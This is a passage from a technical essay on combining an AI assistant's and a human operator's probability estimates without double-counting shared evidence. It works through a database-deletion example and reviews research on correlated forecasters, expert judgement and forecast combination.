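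The overlap between the AI's evidence and the operator's matters more when the AI is on a par with the operator. Suppose an operator is at 90% and a weak AI is at 60%, both from even priors. The pooled credence should be 93% if the AI's evidence is all new and 90% if the operator already had all of it, so a wrong guess about the overlap causes an error of at most about 3 percentage points. If the AI is also at 90%, the correct pooled credence could be anywhere from 90% to 98.8%.

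## Why the dependence is hard to estimate

To find the right figure between 90% and 98.8%, the company needs to know how the AI's and the operator's log-odds vary together among true claims, and separately among false ones. It also needs to know β, the fraction of the AI's log-odds that the operator has already added to their own.

True and false claims need separate figures because two sources can be independent about one group and not the other. In the example where the assistant and the operator both apply the ninety-day rule, their answers are independent among unused databases. Among databases in use, the answers have a correlation of 0.57, because both parties tend to misjudge the seasonal ones. (Mixing the groups would also bring back the fault in raw error correlations, which are high even for forecasters who share nothing.)

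### Data that would identify it

Kong and colleagues point out that four records of each case are enough: the person's credence without the AI, the AI's own credence, the person's credence after seeing the AI's, and the true answer. In their model, the overlap is

λ = covariance of the two log-odds ÷ variance of the AI's log-odds,

where both are calculated among claims with the same true answer. This uses the person's unaided credence. Estimating β takes no outcomes at all, because it is the change in the operator's log-odds divided by the AI's log-odds.

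If the company records only what operators report after reading the AI's output, the same division gives λ + β, because the operator's log-odds now contain βa as well as the shared evidence. The result is 0.5 both for an operator who already held half of the AI's evidence and ignored its report, and for one who held none of that evidence and added half of the AI's log-odds to their own. If the AI is at 90% and an equally capable operator reports 87.5%, the correct pooled probability is 94.1% if the operator ignored the report and 95.5% if they used it. With a possible loss of 20 units, only 95.5% is high enough to justify a deletion.

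The company can separate the two quantities by randomizing, for each database, whether the operator sees the report. The calculation then gives λ for the databases where the operator didn't see the report and λ + β for the others, so the difference is β. The choice has to be random because operators who chose for themselves might open the report mainly for difficult databases, about which their credences would have been different anyway.

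This comparison requires many cases. If the AI and the operators are each right about 76% of the time and half of their evidence overlaps, the estimate of β from 100 databases would be accurate to within about ±0.29. For a β of one half and reports of 90% and 87.5%, with no overlapping evidence, an error of that size means the correct pooled probability could be anywhere from 92% to 98%.

Logging an operator's credence before they open the report is more precise than random withholding, because the company can compare the same person's two answers about the same database. The company can also distinguish an operator who adds the AI's log-odds to their own from one who averages the two, which is hard to do with random withholding alone. However, people who have committed to a number may give the report less weight. The company could check for this by asking only a random half of its operators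 for a first answer.

Even with all four records, the estimate can depend on how researchers measure the person's credence. The ChatBench workers could choose from only three levels of confidence. To get a finer measure, Kong and colleagues replaced each worker's confidence with the share of workers who had answered that question correctly without help. This gave the overlaps of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. When they used the workers' stated confidence and inferred the overlap from how workers revised their answers, they got 0.48 and 0.37, which also reverses the order of the two models. (The same comparison left the workers' awareness of the overlap undetermined.)

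Kong and colleagues prefer the lower figures because those come directly from the covariance, but they don't present them as precise. If an AI and an equally capable operator give probabilities of 90% and 88%, and the prior is even, the pooled probability is 98.0% with an overlap of 0.07 and 94.5% with an overlap of 0.48.

### Too few resolved cases

Suppose the AI and the operator are equally capable, so that λ is the correlation between their log-odds among claims with the same answer. The company calculates a correlation of 0.5 from its records. The table shows how far the true value could plausibly be from 0.5, and how much that would change the pool.

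| Resolved cases | 95% interval for the correlation | Pool if both are at 80% | Pool if AI 90%, operator 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 90% to 84% | 96.6% to 92.3% |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 88% to 85% | 95.3% to 93.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 87% to 86% | 94.7% to 93.8% |

If the assistant needs a probability of at least 95.2% to delete the database, 50 cases are too few to determine whether it should, and 200 are slightly too few. A thousand would be enough to establish that it shouldn't.

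These intervals are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that the correlation is the same for true and false claims. The dangerous cases, where both parties wrongly think a database is unused, are rare. If 80% of old databases are unused, 50 resolved cases include about 10 databases in use, of which perhaps one is seasonal. In the ninety-day example, there is a 69% chance that those 10 would include no shared mistakes. The company might then conclude that the assistant and the operator are independent, although its data would fit a strong dependence nearly as well.

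A larger set of records has the same weakness. In the earlier example of 200 databases, the pooled credence of 92.6% depended on both parties having given high reports to 7 of the 100 databases in use. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3.4% to 13.8%, which would put the pooled credence between 96% and 86%.

More data may help less than the table suggests if a few extreme values dominate. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 10,189 expert estimates of quantities and found that the average percentage error did not stabilize as he added more estimates, because ever larger errors kept appearing. He warns that correlations can behave the same way. Credences have a similar problem on the log-odds scale, where 99.99% is more than four times as far from even chances as 90%. Kong and colleagues had to cap the AI's log-odds because the AI had answered many questions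 either correctly every time or wrongly every time. Their estimate of the workers' trust ranged from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on the cap.

### More operators and more models

With n sources there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may have its own correlation. Five operators and three models make 28 pairs, which means 28 correlations, or 56 if the correlations differ between true and false claims. Each operator also has a β for each model whose output they read.

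*Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) fits a model to the answers of 85 students who judged 180 statements. The students form 3,570 pairs, far too many to estimate a separate correlation for each from 180 statements, so the model derives every correlation from the students' skills and the statements' difficulty. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) also uses a shared hidden structure for the experts' correlation, as part of a method for deciding whether consulting another expert is worthwhile.

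A simpler solution is to assume the same correlation between every pair of forecasters. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* takes this approach while allowing for differences in skill, and its method outperformed the alternatives on economic and experimental forecasts with short histories. A single correlation would suit a group of operators with similar training, but it would suit an AI and five operators less well if only three of the operators had read the report.

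Separate estimates of these correlations can also contradict each other. If an AI's log-odds have a correlation of 0.9 with those of each of two operators, the two operators' log-odds must also be correlated. A company that estimated each pair's correlation from different cases, or asked a different person about each pair, might still put the correlation between the operators at zero, and no pooling formula could use that set of numbers.

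### The missing baseline

Once every operator uses the AI daily, none of them is unexposed. An operator who doesn't see today's report has still read hundreds of earlier ones and may have picked up the AI's rules of thumb. Their unaided credence then reflects some of the AI's evidence, which the calculation treats as overlap.

That is right for pooling today's credences, since the overlap should include whatever both parties hold, regardless of its source. But the company can't tell how much of the overlap the AI has created, so it can't predict whether the overlap will grow. Operators who depend on the report may also do worse than usual when the software withholds it, and then their answers don't show what the others would have thought. Records from before the company adopted the AI could serve as a baseline, but only if there are many of them. Spiro's before-and-after comparison had too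 few questions to detect a small effect.

There was never a version of the model without human influence to use as a baseline. A developer could train a copy without the server maintenance guide and see how its credences changed, though this would be expensive. But no developer can train a comparable language model without any human text. The company can still measure the total dependence from outcomes, but it can't tell how much comes from common origin and how much from cases that would have been hard for anyone.

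### Changing models, subjects and stakes

A company that resolves 50 cases a year and replaces its AI three times a year has about 17 cases for each version. A correlation of 0.5 calculated from 17 cases has a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.79. Combining the versions would give a larger sample, but the overlap may differ between them. Kong and colleagues' preferred method put Llama's overlap with the workers 0.056 above GPT-4o's, with an interval of 0.015 to 0.097. Operators may also change how much weight they give the AI after a new version performs notably well or badly.

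The overlap also varies by subject, as it did in ChatBench. Using ChatBench's average overlap of 0.08 for mathematics, where the estimate was 0.20, would make little difference. Two equally capable sources that both give 80% pool to 93% with an overlap of 0.08 and to 91% with 0.20. The error could be much larger for a company whose operators know one system very well and another hardly at all. Estimating the overlap separately for each subject would avoid this error, but would split an already small sample.

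High-stakes decisions often produce no outcomes to learn from. If the company keeps a database, it may never find out whether anyone needed it. If it deletes only when the assistant and the operator are both confident, they will have agreed in nearly all the cases where it learns the outcome, so it won't learn whether one tends to have doubts when the other is wrong. It could study routine decisions instead, but it would have to assume that the same dependence holds for important ones, which operators may check much more carefully.

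How often the two parties agree can't replace data on outcomes, because independent and dependent forecasters can agree equally often. The earlier pair of independent forecasters, who are each right 90% of the time, agree on 82% of questions. Two forecasters who are each right 70% of the time also agree on 82% if the second copies the first on 57% of questions. Starting from even chances, an answer they agree on has a 98.8% probability of being right for the first pair and 74% for the second.

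### Asking people to judge the correlation

A company without enough records could ask people to estimate the correlation. In *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, Clemen and Reilly (1999) asked 58 business students to estimate the correlations for three pairs of monthly investment returns.

| Pair | Actual correlation | Average direct estimate | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
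| Two US share indices | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chrysler and an index of carmakers | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Chrysler and a drug company | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

On average, the students ranked the pairs correctly but underestimated the two strong correlations. If the true correlation is 0.5, their typical error of about 0.25 is what one would expect from a calculation based on fewer than ten resolved cases. A judged correlation is therefore somewhat useful to a company with no records, but much less useful to one with 50.

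The wording of the question also matters. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods of assessing dependence in two experiments. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate, and participants found it the easiest. Asking for the probability of two things happening together was the least accurate, according to the summary of the results in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017). So a company should probably not ask its staff how often the assistant and the operator would both be wrong, even though that is close to the figure it needs.

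Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging correlation estimates from more experts improved accuracy much more than asking the same expert in more ways, and that averaging only the best experts' estimates worked best. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes, such as the students' tendency to underestimate strong correlations.

These results may not carry over well to an operator and an AI. Werner and colleagues report that some researchers consider direct estimates unreliable even from trained statisticians, though others disagree. They also note that most tests used simple pairs such as height and weight. Anyone can observe many people's heights and weights, but an operator has probably seen few cases in which they and the AI were both wrong. Feedback seems to help, as it does for weather forecasters, but operators get little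 of it when outcomes are rare. People who don't think of the overlap when they combine evidence may also underestimate it when asked.

### Testing expert panels for independence

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have collected many studies in which panels of experts estimated quantities whose true values were known or became known later. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used 28 of these panels to test whether experts' errors are independent. For each question, they noted which experts had guessed too high and which too low. They compared how often each pattern occurred with how often it would occur if the experts' errors were independent.

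They rejected independence at the 5% level in about half of the panels, which they considered weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But the result depended on the number of questions. Among the 26 panels with a reported result, the test rejected independence in none of those with 13 or fewer questions and in 11 of the 12 with 15 or more. Most of the panels where the test did not reject independence had answered too few questions for it to detect dependence.

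Later work supports this interpretation. Cooke examined 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten questions. The average correlation between experts was 0.39, and he rejected independence for most of the panels. A company that finds no significant dependence between its AI and its operators in a dozen cases should therefore not treat their probabilities as independent.

Knowing that experts are dependent doesn't guarantee a better pool. Kallen and Cooke also tried a formula that combines the experts' probability distributions using their average correlation. In both of their examples, the pooled distributions were much narrower than a plain average of the experts' distributions, and worse calibrated. They were still overconfident, even though the formula allowed for correlations of 0.55 and 0.32. But Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with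 multiple experts*, compared several models on all the Delft studies and found that the models that included the correlation forecast better where the experts were correlated. The poor results in the two examples may therefore come from that particular formula, or from using one correlation for every pair of experts.

### When a rough guess beats assuming none

Economists have a related problem when they combine forecasts. In theory, they should weight forecasts using the variances and covariances of past errors, but a simple average often does better in practice. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of such work in *Forecast combinations* and conclude that simple methods are hard to beat.

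Estimation error is the usual explanation for the forecast combination puzzle, the finding that simple averages often beat combinations with estimated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Smith and Wallis showed that a simple average can win when the best weights are close to equal, because estimating them then gains little. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the puzzle to tests too weak to detect real improvements, and shows that more efficient estimation can avoid this.

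These findings are a reason not to spend scarce data on working out which of two similar sources deserves more weight, but they don't justify ignoring the overlap between an AI and its operator. When the forecasts are of a quantity and the weights must sum to 1, equal weights are correct for equally accurate sources, however correlated they are. When log-odds are pooled, equally capable sources should also get equal weights, but the size of those weights, 1/(1 + λ), depends on the overlap, so the findings don't settle how confident the pool should be.

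For two equally capable sources, a guess g gives each source's log-odds a weight of 1/(1 + g), while adding gives each a weight of 1. The guess therefore produces pooled log-odds closer to the correct ones than adding does whenever 0 < g < 2λ/(1 − λ). The table also compares guesses with averaging, which uses a weight of 1/2.

| True overlap λ | Guesses that beat adding | Guesses that beat averaging |
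|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 0.22 | Any below 1 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.50 | Any below 1 |
| 0.5 | Any above 0 | Above 0.20 |
| 0.8 | Any above 0 | Above 0.64 |

If the true overlap is at least one third, any guess between 0 and 1 is better than assuming independence. In that case, a judgment of the correlation that is typically off by 0.25 would be good enough.

When the overlap is small, guessing its size can do more harm than good. If it is 0.07, as Kong and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o, any guess above 0.15 is worse than adding the estimates as if they had no overlap. However, too high a guess leaves the pooled probability too close to 50%, which is less harmful than the overconfidence from adding if an assistant gains 1 unit from a correct deletion and loses 20 from a wrong one.

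A company with a few resolved cases can combine them with a guess about the dependence. Kahn suggests that prior knowledge about the sources, including their dependence, can improve the pool when there is little data. How much a better estimate helps also depends on the decision. Clemen and Reilly changed the correlations in a model of an aircraft purchase by up to 0.25 in either direction, and in half of the cases the expected profit stayed within 7% of its original value. They also cite a cancer screening study that pooled several experts' opinions, where lowering the assumed correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 did not change the ranking of the four best policies. The assistant's decision is more sensitive to the assumed dependence when the pooled credence is close to its threshold, as it is for reports of 90% and 88%.

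## Ways to avoid or limit double counting

A company may do better to prevent some of the dependence between the two credences, or to collect information on what they have in common, than to estimate the dependence from past cases.

### Recording the operator's credence first

The simplest precaution is for the software to ask for the operator's credence before it shows the AI's report. The report hasn't influenced that credence, so the AI has no β to subtract. If the operator enters 70%, the AI's credence is 90% and their evidence is separate, the AI can add the log-odds and get 95.5%. The company has to change its software slightly and make sure that the operator hasn't heard the AI's conclusion from a colleague and that the AI hasn't looked up the operator's.

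This deals with exposure but not common origin, so the assistant still has to allow for anything both parties had already learned, such as the ninety-day rule.

Collecting opinions before people influence each other is an old idea. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Zeckhauser, 1971) quotes a RAND Corporation report on experiments in which face-to-face discussion often made a group's opinion less accurate than the average of its members' opinions without discussion. Those results led to the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a statistical summary of the group's answers, then answer again. A company that used Delphi with an AI in the group should keep the first-round answers, because the AI's view will have influenced the later ones.

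The drawback is that an operator who hasn't read the report can't catch mistakes in it, such as the AI's reliance on a log that someone had wiped. The company can still get some of the benefit of that check by recording the operator's credence first, then showing them the report and asking whether they find a mistake. Suppose the operator approves 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Approval would raise the pooled 95.5% to 97.1%, and an objection would lower it to 72%. The company would have to measure those rates among cases where the operator's first credence was similar, because an operator who already favours deletion will probably approve more reports, good or bad.

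### Pooling the evidence itself

If the AI and the operator can both say what evidence their probabilities rest on, the company can pool that evidence and count each item once. This works whether they share an item because one got it from the other or because both got it from the same source.

Zeckhauser shows that the company loses some information if it knows how much evidence overlaps but not which items. Suppose two investigators measure the same quantity, one 30 times and the other 40 times, and 10 of the measurements are common to both. They would have 60 distinct measurements if they could identify the shared ones, but if they know only how many are shared, their two averages are worth 54.5 distinct measurements. Treating the samples as separate would count 70. The best estimate from the two averages weights each by the number of measurements that only that investigator has, here 20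 and 30.

Clemen (1987), in a paper with the same title, extended the analysis to yes-or-no observations. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, develop that approach into what they call the evidence-first method. Suppose two people estimate the proportion of white balls in an urn after each has seen some draws. Each ball goes back before the next draw. If their estimates are p₁ and p₂, based on n₁ and n₂ draws, the pooled estimate is

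(p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ − W) / (n₁ + n₂ − W − B)

Here W and B are the numbers of white and blue draws that both people have counted. They include a few imaginary draws that represent the common prior, such as one of each colour for people who began with no idea of the proportion.

For example, suppose two people with that prior each see 10 draws, 7 of them white. Counting the imaginary balls, each has 8 white balls out of 12, so each estimates 67%. The pooled estimate depends on which draws they both saw.

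| Draws that both saw | White, counted once | Blue, counted once | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| 3 white, 1 blue | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 white | 11 | 7 | 61% |
| 1 white, 3 blue | 14 | 4 | 78% |

The last three rows have the same amount of overlap, four draws out of ten, but their answers differ by up to 17 percentage points. If the shared draws are all white, the two people have counted the same favorable evidence twice, so the pooled estimate should fall. If most are blue, it should rise. An estimate of λ can't distinguish these cases, so even a perfect estimate of λ gives an answer that is right only on average.

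The method also tracks how much evidence supports the pooled figure. Babic and colleagues describe two people on a hiring committee who put a television developer's chance of making a successful show at 70% and 30%. Each knows eight of the developer's shows, and they have two in common, both failures. The pooled figure is 56%, whereas averaging would give 50%. If they then watched three more failures together, the pooled figure would fall to 47%, or only to 51% if they had started with twice as much evidence.

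The urn formula works for estimating a base rate, such as the share of old databases that are unused, but not for combining evidence about one particular database. If two people have each seen about 1,000 draws and both estimate 10%, their pooled estimate should stay near 10%, whereas adding their log-odds would give about 1%. For a single claim, the equivalent is to list each item of evidence with its likelihood ratio and multiply the prior odds by each ratio once.

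| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| No connections in ninety days | 3 | Both |
| No references in the company's code | 3 | Assistant |
| A colleague in finance opened it last April | 1/4 | Operator |

From even odds, the assistant is at 90% and the operator at 43%. Adding their log-odds gives 87%, but counting each item once gives 69%. (This assumes that the items are conditionally independent of each other.)

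Babic and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no procedure for cases where nobody knows what evidence a credence is based on, so they offer bounds instead. If two people have equal amounts of evidence and both estimate p, the pooled estimate must lie between p/(2 − p) and 2p/(1 + p). For two estimates of 67%, the range is 50% to 80%. The bounds are narrower near 0 and 1, but for two estimates of 90% the range is still 82% to 95%. Such a range can rule out some answers, but it often won't settle a decision.

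### Whether an AI can list its evidence

An AI can produce such a list if developers require it to. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model forecasts in stages. It first calculates a base probability from a quantitative model, such as one based on a share's past returns. It then looks for factors that the base probability leaves out and gives each a number to multiply the odds by. Before multiplying, the language model checks that no factor repeats something already in the base probability, and it merges or drops factors that share an underlying cause.

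These lists did not make the forecasts less accurate. With GPT-5.4, the system's Brier score was 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.134 for the same model when it searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose. The market's prices scored 0.149. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the three scores were 0.087, 0.103 and 0.106, in the same order.

The system calculates its final probability from the list alone, but the model judges the size of each multiplier using what it learned in training. Comparing the assistant's list with the operator's would keep the ninety-day rule from being counted twice, but it wouldn't correct a mistake they both make about how much the rule should change the probability.

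Operators will often be worse than the AI at listing their evidence, as with the one who senses that a database "looks dead", but the company may need only the AI's list. After recording the operator's credence, it could show them the AI's items and ask which they had already taken into account. In the example, the operator would tick the missing connections. The AI would then multiply the operator's odds of 0.75 by 3 for the code search and get 69%, without the operator having to mention the colleague in finance. Recognising familiar evidence is easier than recalling it unprompted, although operators may wrongly believe that they had thought of an item before they saw it on the list.

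### Asking people what others will say

Pivoting, a method from Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, reveals shared information without asking anyone to list it. Each person gives their own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. People who rely on widely shared information expect others to rely on it too, so it affects their predictions about others more than their own estimates.

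Suppose many operators estimate what share of old databases are unused. They have all read the same survey, which puts it at s, and each has private experience of their own. If they give their private experience a weight of w and the survey a weight of 1 − w, and the true share is x, then in a large crowd:

- average estimate: f = (1 − w)s + wx
- average prediction of others' estimates: g = (1 − w)s + wf

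The first line contains x because individual experiences average out to the truth. The second contains f because each operator's best guess about other people's experience is their own estimate. Subtracting one line from the other gives f − g = w(x − f), so

x = f + (f − g)/w

The company doesn't know w. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" sets w to 1, which moves the average by f − g. Rilling recommends moving it by 2(f − g), and proves that 2 is the largest multiple that can't do worse on average than the plain mean in a large crowd. The table shows both corrections when the survey gives 80% and the true share is 60%.

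| Weight on private experience | Average estimate | Average prediction of others | Minimal pivot | Rilling's pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 78.8% | 71.3% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 75% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 67.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |

Pivoting can therefore reduce a bias that everyone learned from the same source, which reweighting the estimates alone could not do. It works because the operators' private experience contradicts the survey, and their predictions about each other show how much of the average comes from the survey. If they had no relevant experience, f and g would be equal and the bias would remain.

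Rilling tested the larger correction on twelve data sets, with crowds of 46 to 165 people. It was more accurate than the plain mean in all twelve, by varying amounts. The typical error fell from 0.460 to 0.422 on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but only from 0.434 to 0.431 for the first full round of a college basketball tournament. In Palley and Soll's own experiments with biased coins, the minimal pivot helped most when the coin was nearly fair and least when it nearly always landed the same way. An assistant that needs to distinguish 94% from 97% may therefore gain little from the minimal pivot.

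A company with only one operator and one AI could still use the second question if it knew w. Suppose the operator estimates that a restore will take 14 hours and predicts that the AI will say 12. If shared and private information deserve equal weight, these answers imply that the shared information points to 10 hours and the operator's private information to 18. If the AI then says 9 hours, its private information points to 8. The best estimate is the average of 10, 18 and 8, which is 12 hours, while averaging the two reports would give 11.5. But if the operator's prediction about the AI were an hour higher, the answer would fall by 40 minutes, and a single operator's errors don't cancel out as they mostly would in a large crowd.

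The company could also ask the AI to predict the probabilities its operators will report. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about what system administrators believe, so its predictions might be good. But asking copies of one model to predict each other would be useless, because copies with the same evidence would predict each other correctly and the correction would be zero.

A related study gives some reason to doubt that the method would work as well with a group of different models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined "surprisingly popular" voting, which chooses the answer that gets more votes than voters expected. They proved that in their setting it favours the correct answer no more strongly, on average, than an ordinary majority vote. They attribute this to language models having less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in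 human crowds. However, their main proof assumes that the models' answers are conditionally independent, which leaves no shared mistake to correct. They say they extend their results beyond that case. They also used correlations between past answers to infer what each model would expect, instead of asking it.

### Rules for unknown dependence

Engineers who combine data from several sensors often can't tell how far the sensors' errors are related. Two tracking stations may both have used the same radar signal, for example, and then exchanged estimates several times. One solution, called covariance intersection, gives the sources weights that sum to 1. If V₁ and V₂ are the error variances of two estimates of the same quantity, the combined estimate has a stated variance V, where

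1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Provided that neither source understates its own variance, the actual error variance is never larger than V, whatever the correlation. It therefore protects against both exposure and common origin, without an estimate of either.

For a single quantity, the rule ignores the less accurate source, because V is smallest when all the weight is on the more accurate one. The rule is more useful when each source is more accurate about a different quantity. Suppose the AI and the operator estimate restore times for two databases. The AI's error variance is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, and the operator's is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. With equal weights, the rule gives a variance of 1.6 for each database, or 3.2 in total, compared with 5 for either party alone. If the company knew that their errors were independent, it could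 reduce the total to 1.6.

With normal distributions, covariance intersection is the same as geometric pooling, the rule suited to identical information. The equivalent for a yes-or-no claim is to average the log-odds. If each party has counted its own evidence correctly, no item counts more than once in the pool. But covariance intersection's guarantee about the size of the error doesn't carry over. Suppose the shared evidence favours deletion by 81 to 1, and each party also has private evidence of 3 to 1 against it. Both parties are at 96.4%, so their average is too, but the correct pooled credence is 90%. An assistant with a deletion threshold of 95.2% would wrongly delete the database.

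Another approach is to calculate the pooled credence for every plausible amount of overlap in the evidence and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the assistant and an equally capable operator both started at even odds that deleting the database was correct, and the operator reached 88% without seeing the assistant's 90%. The pooled odds then lie between about 8, if the overlap is nearly complete, and 66, if there is none. If a correct deletion gains 1 unit, the assistant should delete the database if a mistake would lose less than 8 units and keep it if a mistake would lose more than 66. It needs a better estimate of the overlap only for losses in between, and in those cases it could keep the database until someone has asked the finance department.

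### When an AI of uncertain quality is sure to help

A company that has just adopted an AI may not know how accurate it is, let alone how its errors relate to the operators'. The company might settle for a guarantee that its estimates will be more accurate with the AI than without it. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder work out when such a guarantee is possible. Their decision maker knows how accurate the human's estimates are and how they correlate with the AI's, but not how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. This is because the human's and the AI's estimates are easy to collect for many cases, while the truth is hard to find out.

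The decision maker rescales the human's estimate so that it is calibrated, then adds a small multiple of the AI's. For normally distributed estimates, Byun and Wilder prove that some positive multiple is sure to reduce the mean squared error if, and only if,

γ < δ × u

- δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth.
- γ is the highest plausible covariance between the human's and the AI's estimates once the truth is fixed.
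- u is the share of the variation in the truth that the human's estimates leave unexplained.

The difference δu − γ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the human's error. So the condition requires the AI's estimate to give useful information about the human's error even in the worst case. If the AI's and human's errors are unrelated or tend to be opposite, γ is zero or negative, and any AI that is sure to be somewhat informative will help.

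The next table gives the guaranteed improvement when δ is 0.5, γ is 0.05, and the truth and the AI's estimates each have a variance of 1.

| Variation the human explains | γ must be below | Guaranteed cut in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | 14% |
| 75% | 0.125 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.05 | None |

The better the operator, the lower the error correlation must be for the guarantee to hold. Byun and Wilder describe this as a shift towards automation, because when errors are positively correlated, the case for using the AI depends on the operator being weak. A decision maker who knew exactly how accurate the AI was could benefit from any new information in its estimates, even if the errors were correlated.

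For decisions such as whether to delete a database, one proposal is to follow the human's judgment unless the AI's evidence is strong enough to justify overruling it under every plausible assumption.

### Error correlations and contrarian prompts

Byun and Wilder then measured how human and AI errors correlate in practice. They compared GPT-5 with human experts on 181 ForecastBench questions, and GPT-5-mini with people who had predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They also tried several prompts meant to make the AI's errors less like people's. In the contrarian prompt, for example, they asked the AI for "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

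| | AI's mean squared error | Correlation with human errors | Error of human and AI combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary prompt | 0.451 | 0.96 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian prompt | 0.216 | 0.50 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary prompt | 0.0285 | 0.22 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian prompt | 0.0351 | −0.34 | 0.00490 |

The rescaled human forecasts alone had errors of 0.154 on ForecastBench and 0.00524 in the survey experiments, so the AI added almost nothing in the first case and little in the second. Only the contrarian prompt, and only in the survey experiments, made the correlation negative. Another prompt, which told the AI to predict and correct for people's errors, raised the ForecastBench correlation to 0.995.

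The ForecastBench figures are suspicious. Before rescaling, the experts' error was 0.514, about twice the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Byun and Wilder may have swapped yes and no when they coded the outcomes. A calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of B would then appear to score 1 − 3B, so an apparent 0.514 would correspond to a true score of 0.162, close to the 0.154 after rescaling. A swap would also explain why telling the AI to contradict typical forecasters halved its error. This is a guess, because Byun and Wilder don't explain how they coded the outcomes.

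If the outcomes were swapped, the 0.96 would be too high, but correcting it would not remove the correlation. If both forecasters were calibrated and half of the questions resolved yes, the correct figure would be about 0.89. By the earlier formula for raw error correlations, two independent forecasters this accurate would have a correlation of about 0.69. A correlation of 0.89 would therefore still be evidence of some dependence, but not that GPT-5 and the experts were almost interchangeable.

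Byun and Wilder also tested whether weights fitted to some topics work for others. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, weights from the other topics gave about six times the error of weights fitted to that topic. For several other topics, the two sets of weights gave similar errors. So a company that pools credences about a new kind of system should not assume that its old weights still apply.

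### Supplying what the operator lacks

Prompting an AI to be contrarian can lower the correlation between its errors and the operator's without adding any evidence. If the AI turned every 80% into 20%, its errors would look much less like the operator's, but anyone who knew about the change could reverse it and recover the original estimates. To be more useful to the operator, the AI has to find or report evidence that the operator doesn't have.

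The assistant could report only the evidence that is new to the operator. Suppose it has two pieces of evidence that a database is unused, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the operator already knows one of them. Starting from even chances, the two pieces together support a credence of 90%, and the new piece alone supports 75%. An operator at 70% who added the log-odds of the 75% would get 87.5%, which is correct. Adding the log-odds of the 90% would give 95.5%, because the shared evidence would be counted twice. Reporting only the new evidence would suit people like the radiologists, who treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, because the reported evidence would in fact be independent.

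Such output may be less accurate on its own, as the 75% is here. In the survey experiments, likewise, the contrarian prompt raised the AI's own error by 23% but lowered the combined error by 4%, so a benchmark that scores the AI alone would count the change as a loss. Such output could also cause harm in practice. A new operator who hadn't heard of the ninety-day rule wouldn't learn about it from a report that left it out, and an assistant acting without an operator would need the full 90%. The assistant could avoid these problems by reporting both figures separately and labeling the one to add to the operator's own credence.

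Byun and Wilder recommend making complementary information an explicit goal of training and evaluation. For instance, a developer could reward a model for the accuracy of the combined forecast instead of its own. The model would then adapt to what the operators in the training data knew. But operators learn from the reports they read, so evidence that was new to them during the model's training may be familiar by the time the company uses the model.
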